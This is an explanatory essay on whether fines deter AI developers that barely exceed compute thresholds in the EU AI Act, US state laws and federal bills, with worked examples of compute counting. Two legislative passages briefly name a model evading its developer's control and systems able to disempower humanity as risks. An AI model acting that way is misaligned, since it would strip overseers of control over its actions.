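# Whether penalties deter AI developers who only just cross a regulatory threshold

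## What a threshold does and what a marginal crossing is

Laws on artificial intelligence in the European Union and several US states place extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as testing the models for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents to a public authority. Lawmakers decide which developers owe these duties by setting a numerical threshold, usually for the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, while the US state laws set it at 10^26 and add a test of company revenue. A developer that neglects its duties risks a fine. It is unclear whether the fine influences a developer only slightly over the threshold, because that developer could easily train a slightly smaller model and owe none of the extra duties.

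### Training compute

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a computer adjusts as it works through training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 would therefore take roughly a thousand such chips a full year, and longer in practice, since chips seldom run at their rated speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. These figures assume a rental price they call optimistic and exclude staff and earlier experiments.

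Lawmakers care about large-scale harm, but nobody can measure it in advance, so they use compute as an indirect indicator. More compute tends to lower a model's error on its training task (researchers call these patterns scaling laws). Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage when someone misuses it or when it fails. All three relationships are imprecise, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

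Training compute is a practical measure for a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data. The developer would do so anyway to budget for the run. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the design or the data. Because compute costs money, a compute threshold also applies mainly to firms that can afford the duties.

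A marginal crossing exceeds the threshold by an amount that is small relative to either the measurement error or the developer's scale. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and a developer counts 1.05 × 10^25 for its model. If the count could be off by 10% in either direction, neither the developer nor the regulator can be sure that the model crossed. If the developer also runs training jobs of 10^26 FLOP, it could give up the excess with little effect on its work. Heim and Koessler write that the exact counting method is not critical because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. They are right about a developer whose runs grow at that rate, since a 5% excess is less than two weeks' growth. But the counting method may determine whether the law applies to a developer that means to stop near the threshold.

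The kind of developer that only just crosses a threshold has changed. In July 2024, Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the research arm of a Canadian model developer, reported that few known models reached either the European threshold or the 10^26 threshold in a US executive order, since revoked. At the end of November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 because it was about a hundred times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks is a party to that dispute, and his figure is a round number. If it is roughly correct, a model just above 10^25 is now more likely to come from a smaller company, or from the cheaper end of a large company's range, than to be one of the leading models.

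### Capability thresholds

The other kind of threshold is based on what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define capability thresholds as abilities, set in advance, that require additional safety measures if a model has them. One example would be the ability to give terrorists effective help in developing a new toxin. So far these thresholds appear mostly in developers' own published policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and notes that regulators have instead used training compute as a proxy.

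For deterrence, compute and capability thresholds differ in when a developer can tell where it stands and in who does the measuring. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before it spends the money, so it can plan to finish just below a compute threshold. It learns what the model can do only by testing it, after much or all of the money has been spent. An outsider can check a compute count fairly mechanically, but the result of a capability test depends on which tests the testers choose and how hard they try to elicit the capability, and the testers often work for the developer.

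Koessler and colleagues propose using compute as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look, and capability tests to trigger safeguards. They also discuss risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. Under US aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal measure, but do not think anyone can yet estimate AI risk well enough to rely on them.

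### Crossing the line is lawful

Crossing most existing AI thresholds gives a developer new duties. It is not an offence in itself, as exceeding a speed limit is. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its large-scale risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has the same structure. The lawyer Jonathan Tam explains in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Both laws penalise developers for failing to carry out these duties.

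Thresholds that prohibit an activity outright have so far only been proposed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international AI agreements, separates "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the eight proposals give figures, and their strict thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so some of them would outlaw models that companies already sell. In the US Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Recommendations that California's governor released in November 2026 include a state power to cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to design their own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading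 AI Safety Standards* (2026). If any of these proposals became law, crossing the threshold would itself be the violation, and one could ask directly whether the punishment deters it.

### Three questions and four options

Under the laws in force, "does the penalty deter?" has to be split up.

Penalties can deter developers from crossing a threshold only indirectly, because they apply to breaches of the duties that follow, not to the crossing itself. A developer that stays below the threshold avoids the cost of those duties. If it expects to get away with ignoring them, it has no reason to stay below, but if it expects punishment, it has to count them as a real expense. A heavier or more certain fine may therefore lead some developers to stay below the threshold and others to comply.

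Whether penalties deter developers from crossing the threshold and then ignoring the duties is a question of deterrence in the ordinary sense. Comparing the cost of complying with the sanction a developer can expect will largely answer it.

Whether a threshold deters developers who have already crossed it from going further depends on whether the legal consequences increase with distance past it. If the same duties and the same maximum fine apply at 1.1 × 10^25 and at 10^27, a developer that has crossed gains no legal benefit by stopping. Marginal deterrence is the extra restraint that comes from punishing a worse violation more heavily than a lesser one, and a single threshold with a single set of consequences provides very little of it.

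It is also unclear whether lawmakers should want developers to stay below the threshold. Heim and Koessler say a compute threshold has two main purposes: to help regulators anticipate what is coming and to make companies study the risks of what they build. A developer that stays below it by training a weaker model has presumably removed some of the risk. But if the developer matches the ability of models above the threshold by other means, the risk remains and the regulator can no longer see it.

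One of four options for a developer whose planned model falls near a threshold is to stay below it, either through real restraint or by designing around the compute count. *Beyond Training* (2026) credits Pistillo and Villalobos with identifying four techniques for reaching frontier abilities under a training-compute threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model and letting the finished model use more computation on each answer. None of the threshold laws it compares attaches a duty to the computation a model uses to answer.

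A developer can cross the threshold and comply. If it is one percent over, it must do the same evaluations and file the same reports as a developer at double the threshold, so a small excess does not reduce the cost of compliance.

A developer that crosses the threshold can contest the classification, at least in Europe. Under the EU AI Act, training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP creates a rebuttable presumption that it belongs in the systemic-risk category, which is meant for the most capable general-purpose models. The presumption holds unless the developer disproves it. The developer can accept the compute count and argue that its model still doesn't belong in the category. It can also dispute the count itself, but that argument has much chance only if the model is just over the threshold.

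A developer can also cross the threshold and not comply, most crudely by telling no one. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from late 2024, finds it hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions on a model and then brazenly lying to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. This is persuasive for the largest developers, but less so near 10^25, where the final run may cost a small fraction of that. It also doesn't address a developer that notifies the regulator and files every document but does little of the testing the documents describe. A developer can fail to comply unintentionally, too. If it honestly counts 0.98 × 10^25, it believes it has stayed below the threshold, but a regulator that counts differently may conclude that the model should have been reported.

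### Notches and bunching

Many airlines carry a suitcase of up to 23 kilograms at no extra charge and charge a flat fee for a heavier one. A passenger with a 23.5-kilogram suitcase pays the same fee as one with a 28-kilogram suitcase. Economists use the term "notch" for a threshold where going slightly over causes a jump in total cost. If the airline charged for each extra kilogram instead, there would be no notch, and the extra half kilogram would cost little.

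If an airline charges extra for suitcases over 23 kilograms, we would expect many to weigh just under the limit and few just over it. This pattern is called bunching, and it is the usual sign that people have adjusted to a rule. It does not show how they adjusted, because a passenger who leaves a pair of shoes at home and one who wears a second coat can check in identical suitcases. Only the first passenger reduces the weight the aircraft carries.

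An AI threshold creates a notch because all the duties begin at once, and the size of the notch is the cost of meeting them. A developer can make a model more capable without moving closer to the threshold by using computation the law does not count.

### The dispute over counting compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter. They argue that cruder measures should trigger cheaper and less final duties, and that capability tests should determine which safeguards a model needs. A legislature that followed this advice would also keep the notch small, so developers would gain little by staying below the threshold. *Transformer* adds that without some filter, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which would hurt startups most.

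Heim and Koessler also think compute is a hard measure to cheat, because a developer that uses less of it with the same methods ends up with a less capable model. That is a good argument about a developer that would have to cut its compute from 10^26 to 10^25, but it is much weaker for a marginal crosser, which needs to cut only a few percent and would lose very little capability.

Dean Ball reached the opposite conclusion in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in his policy newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He compares compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates US banks differently according to their size. Size thresholds also distort behaviour, but companies generally want to grow, which counteracts the temptation to stay small. Compute, however, is an expense that developers try to cut anyway, so a compute threshold gives them one more reason to use less. Ball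 expects a fixed threshold to cover a growing share of the industry as computing gets cheaper, and a rising one to miss smaller developers that reach the same abilities with less compute.

In its primer, Cohere argues that a compute threshold measures the wrong thing, because better data and training methods can make a model more capable without more compute, and the harm a model does depends heavily on where it is deployed. Cohere points out that its Aya 23 model, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. It also predicts that developers will limit their training compute to stay under the threshold and make up the performance in other ways. Cohere develops models and so has an interest in where the threshold falls, but the comparison between Aya 23 and BLOOM doesn't depend on that, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists several of the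 same defects. The report concludes that compute may still be the most attractive measure of its type, but that lawmakers should not use it alone.

These views are mostly closer than they sound, because all of these writers accept that compute tracks risk imperfectly and that models are getting more efficient. Heim and Koessler regard the efficiency gains as natural progress rather than evasion of the law, while Ball thinks the law speeds them up. Both could be right, but the two causes are difficult to tell apart. A developer that stays under 10^25 to save money may release much the same model, with the same compute figure, as one that does so to escape the duties.

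## What crossing the line triggers and which penalties follow

The duties and possible penalties for a developer whose model slightly exceeds a threshold vary more from place to place than the thresholds themselves do. In Europe, the maximum fine is the same above and below 10^25 FLOP. In California, a developer over the compute threshold can have duties under the act but face no civil penalty for neglecting them.

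### The EU AI Act

Some of the AI Act's duties begin well below 10^25. Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must document it, inform the businesses that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Crossing 10^25 adds duties on evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reporting, so the notch includes only the cost of these added duties. The notch is larger for a developer that releases its model under an open-source licence, because the act exempts that developer from most of the documentation until the model enters the systemic-risk category.

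Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission, starting when the model passes the threshold or when the developer learns that it will. A developer that plans a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP knows this before training starts, so its two weeks may run out while the model is still far below the threshold. If a developer planned 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP and overshot, the two weeks start when it notices.

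A developer that wants to rebut the presumption must send its arguments with the notification. It has to show that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

Stopping at 0.95 × 10^25 does not guarantee an exemption either. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. The criteria in the act's Annex XIII include the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer must wait at least six months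 before asking the Commission to reconsider a designation.

Article 101, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*, allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. Giving misleading information and refusing the Commission access to a model are separate grounds for a fine. The maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover of €500 million or less, and 3% of turnover above that. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of its turnover.

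Article 101 of the EU AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model, so crossing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP doesn't change the maximum fine, but it adds duties that the developer can be fined for breaching. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. For a company whose revenue depends on one model, withdrawal could easily cost more than the fine.

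### California's two lines

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting the revenue of its affiliates. The definitions in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) include as an affiliate anyone who controls the developer, or whom it controls, directly or through intermediaries. A high-revenue parent company therefore can't avoid the revenue test by putting its models in a subsidiary with no sales.

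Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

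Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) makes "a large frontier developer" liable for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident or departing from its own framework. This penalty clause is narrower than the duties, since it doesn't mention frontier developers with less revenue. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

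So a startup with $200 million in revenue that trains a model at 1.1 × 10^26 has to report incidents, but faces no civil penalty under this clause if it doesn't. The attorney general might sue under California's general unfair-competition law, which treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice and carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. It is uncertain whether a court would allow that, since the legislature wrote a penalty for large developers only. The startup may comply anyway because of its reputation or its investors, or because it expects its revenue to pass $500 million soon. But the penalty gives it almost no reason to stay below the compute line.

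A company with $2 billion in revenue becomes liable to the full penalty as soon as it qualifies as a frontier developer. Another company, already above 10^26 operations, becomes liable only in the calendar year after its revenue passes $500 million. Revenue is a second threshold for that company, although few companies would turn away customers to avoid a fine of this size.

Europe and California therefore treat small developers in opposite ways. Europe's maximum fine is fixed at €15 million for companies with a turnover below about €500 million, so it can take a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. California's penalty does not apply to companies with a turnover below $500 million.

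### New York and Illinois

Amendments made after New York's RAISE Act was signed brought it much closer to California's law. The act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations of training compute and $500 million in annual revenue. It requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Illinois's SB 315 has the same maximum penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a draft in Congress, listed SB 315 as awaiting the governor's signature.

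The penalty can triple for a repeat violation, regardless of how far the model exceeds the threshold. A developer that trains a model with 1.05 × 10^26 operations and misses a second deadline could pay three times as much as one that uses 10^27 operations and misses its first.

New York legislators have since proposed daily fines. According to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would allow up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A repeat violation lasting 30 days could therefore cost $90 million, compared with $3 million under the present law. The bill would also cover any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, which would include a well-funded company that trains large models but sells very little. It would also require annual outside audits,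 quarterly reports on research done by AI systems, and a senior officer's certification of the company's filings. These requirements would increase the burden a developer takes on when it crosses the threshold.

### Bills in Congress

The US has no federal law of this kind, but members of Congress have proposed several, and daily penalties are common among them. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, sponsor the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce to set binding standards. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, puts the maximum penalty at $250,000 "per violation, per day" in one place and at $250,000 per day in another. A developer that neglects four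 duties for 30 days would face up to $30 million on the first reading and $7.5 million on the second. Mills's article is a secondary account from an AI news site, so both readings need checking against the bill.

Warner had introduced another bill in July that has no compute threshold. The text from Sen. Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs at a high level, or could be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. According to *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, a developer that denies the National Security Agency access for testing could pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stays available without the guidance that testing produces. The Attorney General would first have to notify the developer and give it seven days to comply. A developer that honestly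 misjudged whether its model met the definition could comply within those seven days and pay nothing.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is much harsher. It would set up an evaluation programme under the Secretary of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the finished model's parameters) on request, and could not deploy a covered model, even as open source, unless they complied. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. A court could not go below that minimum even if it thought exceeding the threshold by 5% was trivial, so ten days of non-compliance would cost the smallest covered developer at least $10 million.

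The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft from June 2026, would penalise violations at up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call (2026). Large developers would have to hire a licensed outside body to check their compliance twice a year, and could face the daily penalty for as long as they failed to meet the audit requirements or misrepresented something material. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft includes a revenue threshold in its definition of a frontier developer. A developer with a big model and little revenue, which has some duties under California's middle tier, would therefore fall outside the definition and lose those duties.

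The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House the following month, treats such developers differently. The bill text from Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), includes a tier of "very large" frontier developers, whose safety frameworks a licensed outside body must assess. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay about the bill, explains that a test based on AI spending would catch companies with modest revenue. Its example is SSI, Ilya Sutskever's company, which the essay values at $32 billion. The test counts AI spending regardless of how it is classified in the accounts, and the duties seem to start the day a developer crosses a threshold. Under California's rule, a company that passes $500 million in revenue in March has until the following January.

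### The Anthropic draft and the objection to 10^25

In October 2026 the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to outside evaluators. It classes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks objected to the draft on X. He said some of the ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and hurt startups.

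Anthropic's framework of June 2026, on which the draft builds, addressed this with a second condition. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a covered developer must also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Heim and Koessler estimate that a final run of 10^25 costs $7 million, so a startup could cross the compute line many times in a year without coming near either figure. If the bill keeps this condition, it would leave most startups alone, and Sacks's "eventually" would mean only after they had become large companies. If the bill applies the compute line alone, his objection is strong, for the reason Ball gave about fixed thresholds.

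Anthropic responded to critics of its draft bill. In a statement included in the blogger thezvi's post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, agreed that parts of the draft could be better and promised clearer language on how far it would override state laws. He also said the Commerce Department should be able to ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards. thezvi was unpersuaded, mainly because he thought the federal standard too weak to justify overriding the states. Cimino's explanation of the blocking power bears on deterrence, and the condition that safeguards be inadequate remains the better reply to Sacks.

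According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A model at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP is unlikely to meet the test for blocking in 2026, when much larger models are on sale, so its developer would have little reason to fear this sanction, however severe.

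### Rules that make the crossing an offence

Under the proposed international agreements with strict compute caps, governments could punish developers simply for exceeding the cap and raise the penalty with the size of the excess, as many countries do for speeding. They would also have to allow for counting error, or careful developers would need to stay well below the cap. Treaties primarily bind states, so each government would need a domestic law to punish its own developers, and penalties could differ between countries.

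The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a prohibition of this type inside the United States, based on capability instead of compute. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The AP report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), describes the first definition as exceeding human ability and doesn't mention matching it. The difference between matching and exceeding could determine whether a system that only just qualifies is legal. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also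 pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

The prison term would frighten executives more than a corporate fine, but the definition sets no numerical limit, so a developer would have to guess how a prosecutor would judge its test results. A cautious company might stop far short of the line, while a confident one might decide that its system didn't qualify. The bill is unlikely to pass in the present Congress.

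### The rules side by side

The table covers the laws and proposals with the clearest sanctions. Its last column shows whether the penalty rises with the seriousness of the breach, not with how far the model exceeds the threshold.

| Rule | Line | Second condition | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Who can impose it | Grows with size or duration of breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP (presumption), or designation | None | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Yes, up to the maximum |
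| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million for any civil penalty | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | $1 million per violation | Court, on the attorney general's suit | With severity and number of violations |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | Safety framework, incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | Court, on the attorney general's suit | With repetition |
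| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | Similar to New York | $1 million, then $3 million | Court, on the attorney general's suit | With repetition |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (bill) | As now, plus $1 billion spent on models over three years | As now for the existing line | Adds audits, research reports and certification | $1 million a day, then $3 million a day | As now | With duration and repetition |
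| Warner–Schatz–Kim bill | Advanced AI systems | None reported | Meet the new board's standards | $250,000 per violation per day, as reported | Federal government | With duration |
| Warner's July bill | Dangerous capability | None | Register the model, give access for testing | At least $100,000 a day | Federal government, after notice from the Attorney General | With duration |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 FLOP | None | Join the evaluation programme | At least $1 million a day | Federal government | With duration |
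| Anthropic draft | 10^25 FLOP | In the June framework, $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending a year | Tests, safety plans, incident reports, outside evaluation | Court order halting the model, as reported | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | No, depends on the predicted harm |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, defined by capability | None | Do not develop or deploy | 20 years in prison for some violations | Federal courts | Varies with the type of violation |

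### Five percent over and five hundred percent over

Suppose two companies have the same turnover, and neither notifies the Commission nor evaluates its model. The first company's model used 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and the second's used 6 × 10^25, which is 500% over the threshold. Both companies face the same maximum fine, and no formula in the AI Act or the three state laws bases the fine on how far a model exceeds the threshold. Any difference between their fines has to come from the discretion of whoever sets the amount.

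In Europe, the two companies would probably differ most in fault, because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches. The first company can plausibly argue that it counted carefully and arrived at 0.99 × 10^25, and if the Commission believes it, the company won't be fined for failing to notify. The second company can't plausibly make that argument, because a sixfold difference is too large to overlook by accident. But if the first company knew it was 5% over and kept quiet, it is as much at fault as the second.

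The Commission must then weigh the "nature, gravity and duration" of the breach, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, taking into account proportionality and any commitments the company made under a code of practice. How far a model exceeds the compute threshold fits most naturally under gravity, because compute is some evidence of capability, and leaving a more capable model untested exposes the public to more danger. But a model trained with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP that helps its users make a pathogen would be a graver case than a larger model that could not.

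The two infringements may differ little in duration. The duty to notify begins once a developer knows that its model will cross 10^25, so if both companies planned their runs, the duty began at about the same time for both. If neither planned to cross and each trained for 90 days at a constant rate, the first model passed the threshold about four days before the end of training and the second about 75 days before. That 71-day gap matters less the longer the models stay on the market before the Commission finds out.

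Proportionality favours the first company, but Article 101 also requires fines to be dissuasive, and a token fine would not dissuade a company with billions in turnover. If the company thinks the fine is too high, it can challenge it before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court has unlimited jurisdiction over these penalties, under the passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, so the judges can raise or lower the fine.

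California's severity standard gives judges similar discretion with less guidance. The violation is a missing document or an unreported incident, so failing to publish a framework is the same violation whether the model was trained with 1.05 × 10^26 or 6 × 10^26 operations. A judge could still treat the omission as more severe for the more dangerous model. The $1 million ceiling limits how far apart the two penalties can be, unless the developer of the larger model also committed more violations.

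Daily penalties would be the same for a developer 5% over the threshold and one 500% over, unless one of them took longer to comply. The developer 5% over could therefore pay more if it was slow to file its reports and the other filed a week late. Unlike a single capped fine, daily penalties give a developer that has already broken the rules a reason to stop.

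## Measuring how far a model is over a compute line

A regulator can treat a developer 5% over a threshold differently from one 500% over only if it can tell them apart. Developers calculate training compute from the model's design or from the hours the chips ran, because no instrument records it directly. Each method has its own sources of error. Either one will detect an excess of 500%, but may not detect an excess of 5%.

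### Two ways to calculate training compute

The first method needs the number of parameters and the amount of training text, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, it runs the token through the model to get a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about four more.

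The rule works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Developers of these models should count only the parameters each token uses, because counting all of them can give a compute estimate several times too high.

The second method starts from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which accept either method, give the formula as:

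training compute = chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of peak speed that a chip achieves, and it is usually the least certain of the four numbers. A developer can measure it from its own logs, but an outsider normally has to assume a value. For two of the eight models in its worked examples, the Commission took the chip-hours from the models' published documentation and assumed a utilisation of 50%.

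Chips also do some arithmetic that the Commission doesn't count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter to eight, so a developer that forgets to subtract the repeated work will get a hardware figure a third too high.

### A model 8% over the European threshold

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 150 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 8% over the European threshold. The developer would have to cut its training text by 7.5%, to 11.1 trillion tokens, to bring the result just under the threshold, at 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP.

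The hardware method can produce the same total. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and 4,000 of them running for 79 days at 40% utilisation perform 1.08 × 10^25 operations. At 37% utilisation, they would perform just under 10^25 in the same time. Misjudging utilisation by three percentage points can therefore put this model on the wrong side of the threshold.

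The rule of thumb ignores attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the same passage. The European Commission treats this computation as negligible for large models, and for most purposes it is. But in a model of this size with typical proportions, trained on passages of about 8,000 tokens, attention adds roughly 6% to the total, which would raise the smaller version from 9.99 × 10^24 to about 1.06 × 10^25. Longer passages would add more.

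Even the rounding in the notification obscures a small excess. The Commission asks for the figure to two significant digits, so the developer of the larger version would report 1.1 × 10^25. A developer at 1.04 × 10^25 would report 1.0 × 10^25, which doesn't show that the model is above 10^25, as it must be for the act's presumption to apply.

### What counts towards the European total

The AI Act counts the cumulative computation that goes into a model. The Commission generally expects developers to include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the main training run and any fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Operations count equally regardless of their numerical precision, so a developer can't reduce the total by switching to lower-precision arithmetic.

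The count continues after release, because the Commission treats all later training by the developer, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's life. The 11.1-trillion-token version has only 10^22 FLOP to spare, enough for about 11 billion more tokens of training, and a modest round of fine-tuning could use that up. A developer that wants to stay below 10^25 FLOP therefore has to leave room for any later training it expects to do.

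Developers must also count the computation used to produce synthetic data, meaning training text written by an AI model, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes text they discard, so if a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Writing a token takes one forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, so a 150-billion-parameter model that writes a trillion tokens uses about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 3% of the threshold, enough to take the smaller version over it.

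The exclusions are harder to reconcile with the general rule. Developers may sensibly leave out safety tests, failed experiments and research done only to learn better methods, since none of that computation goes into the model itself. But they may also leave out the training of any "parent" model used in distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. Suppose a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP was distilled from a parent trained with 10^26. The parent's training surely contributed to the smaller model's abilities, yet the smaller model stays below the threshold unless generating the parent's outputs took enough computation to push the total over it.

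This exclusion has a practical justification. A company that learns from a competitor's model often doesn't know how much compute the competitor used, and a company that distils one parent into ten small models would otherwise have to report the parent's training ten times. However, a distilled model can be much more capable than one would expect from its compute figure. The Commission's remaining safeguard is its power to designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities.

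### The 30% margin

A developer may use any estimation method, so long as the result is "in the providers' best judgement, accurate within an overall error margin of 30%". The margin applies to the reported figure, so if the developer in the example reports 1.08 × 10^25, the report counts as accurate if the true total is between 0.76 × 10^25 and 1.40 × 10^25.

The threshold stays at 10^25 despite the 30% margin. A developer whose best estimate is 1.08 × 10^25 has to notify the Commission, even though the true figure may be below 10^25. It can't report a lower number from within the margin, because that would no longer be its best estimate. The margin protects a developer whose honest estimate of 10^25 or a little less turns out to be too low. Because the 30% applies to the reported figure, an honest estimate of exactly 10^25 is acceptable even if the model really used 1.3 × 10^25.

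The Commission allows such a wide margin mainly because developers must make their first estimate before training begins, when they don't yet know how well the chips will perform or how much fine-tuning the model will need. Once training is over, the developer has logs and can estimate compute with an error much smaller than 30%. A developer that first estimated less than 10^25 must keep tracking its actual and expected compute use throughout training and afterwards, and must document its assumptions, method and uncertainty. So an honest forecast of 0.97 × 10^25 at the start of training stops being a good defence if, a year later, the logs add up to 1.06 × 10^25.

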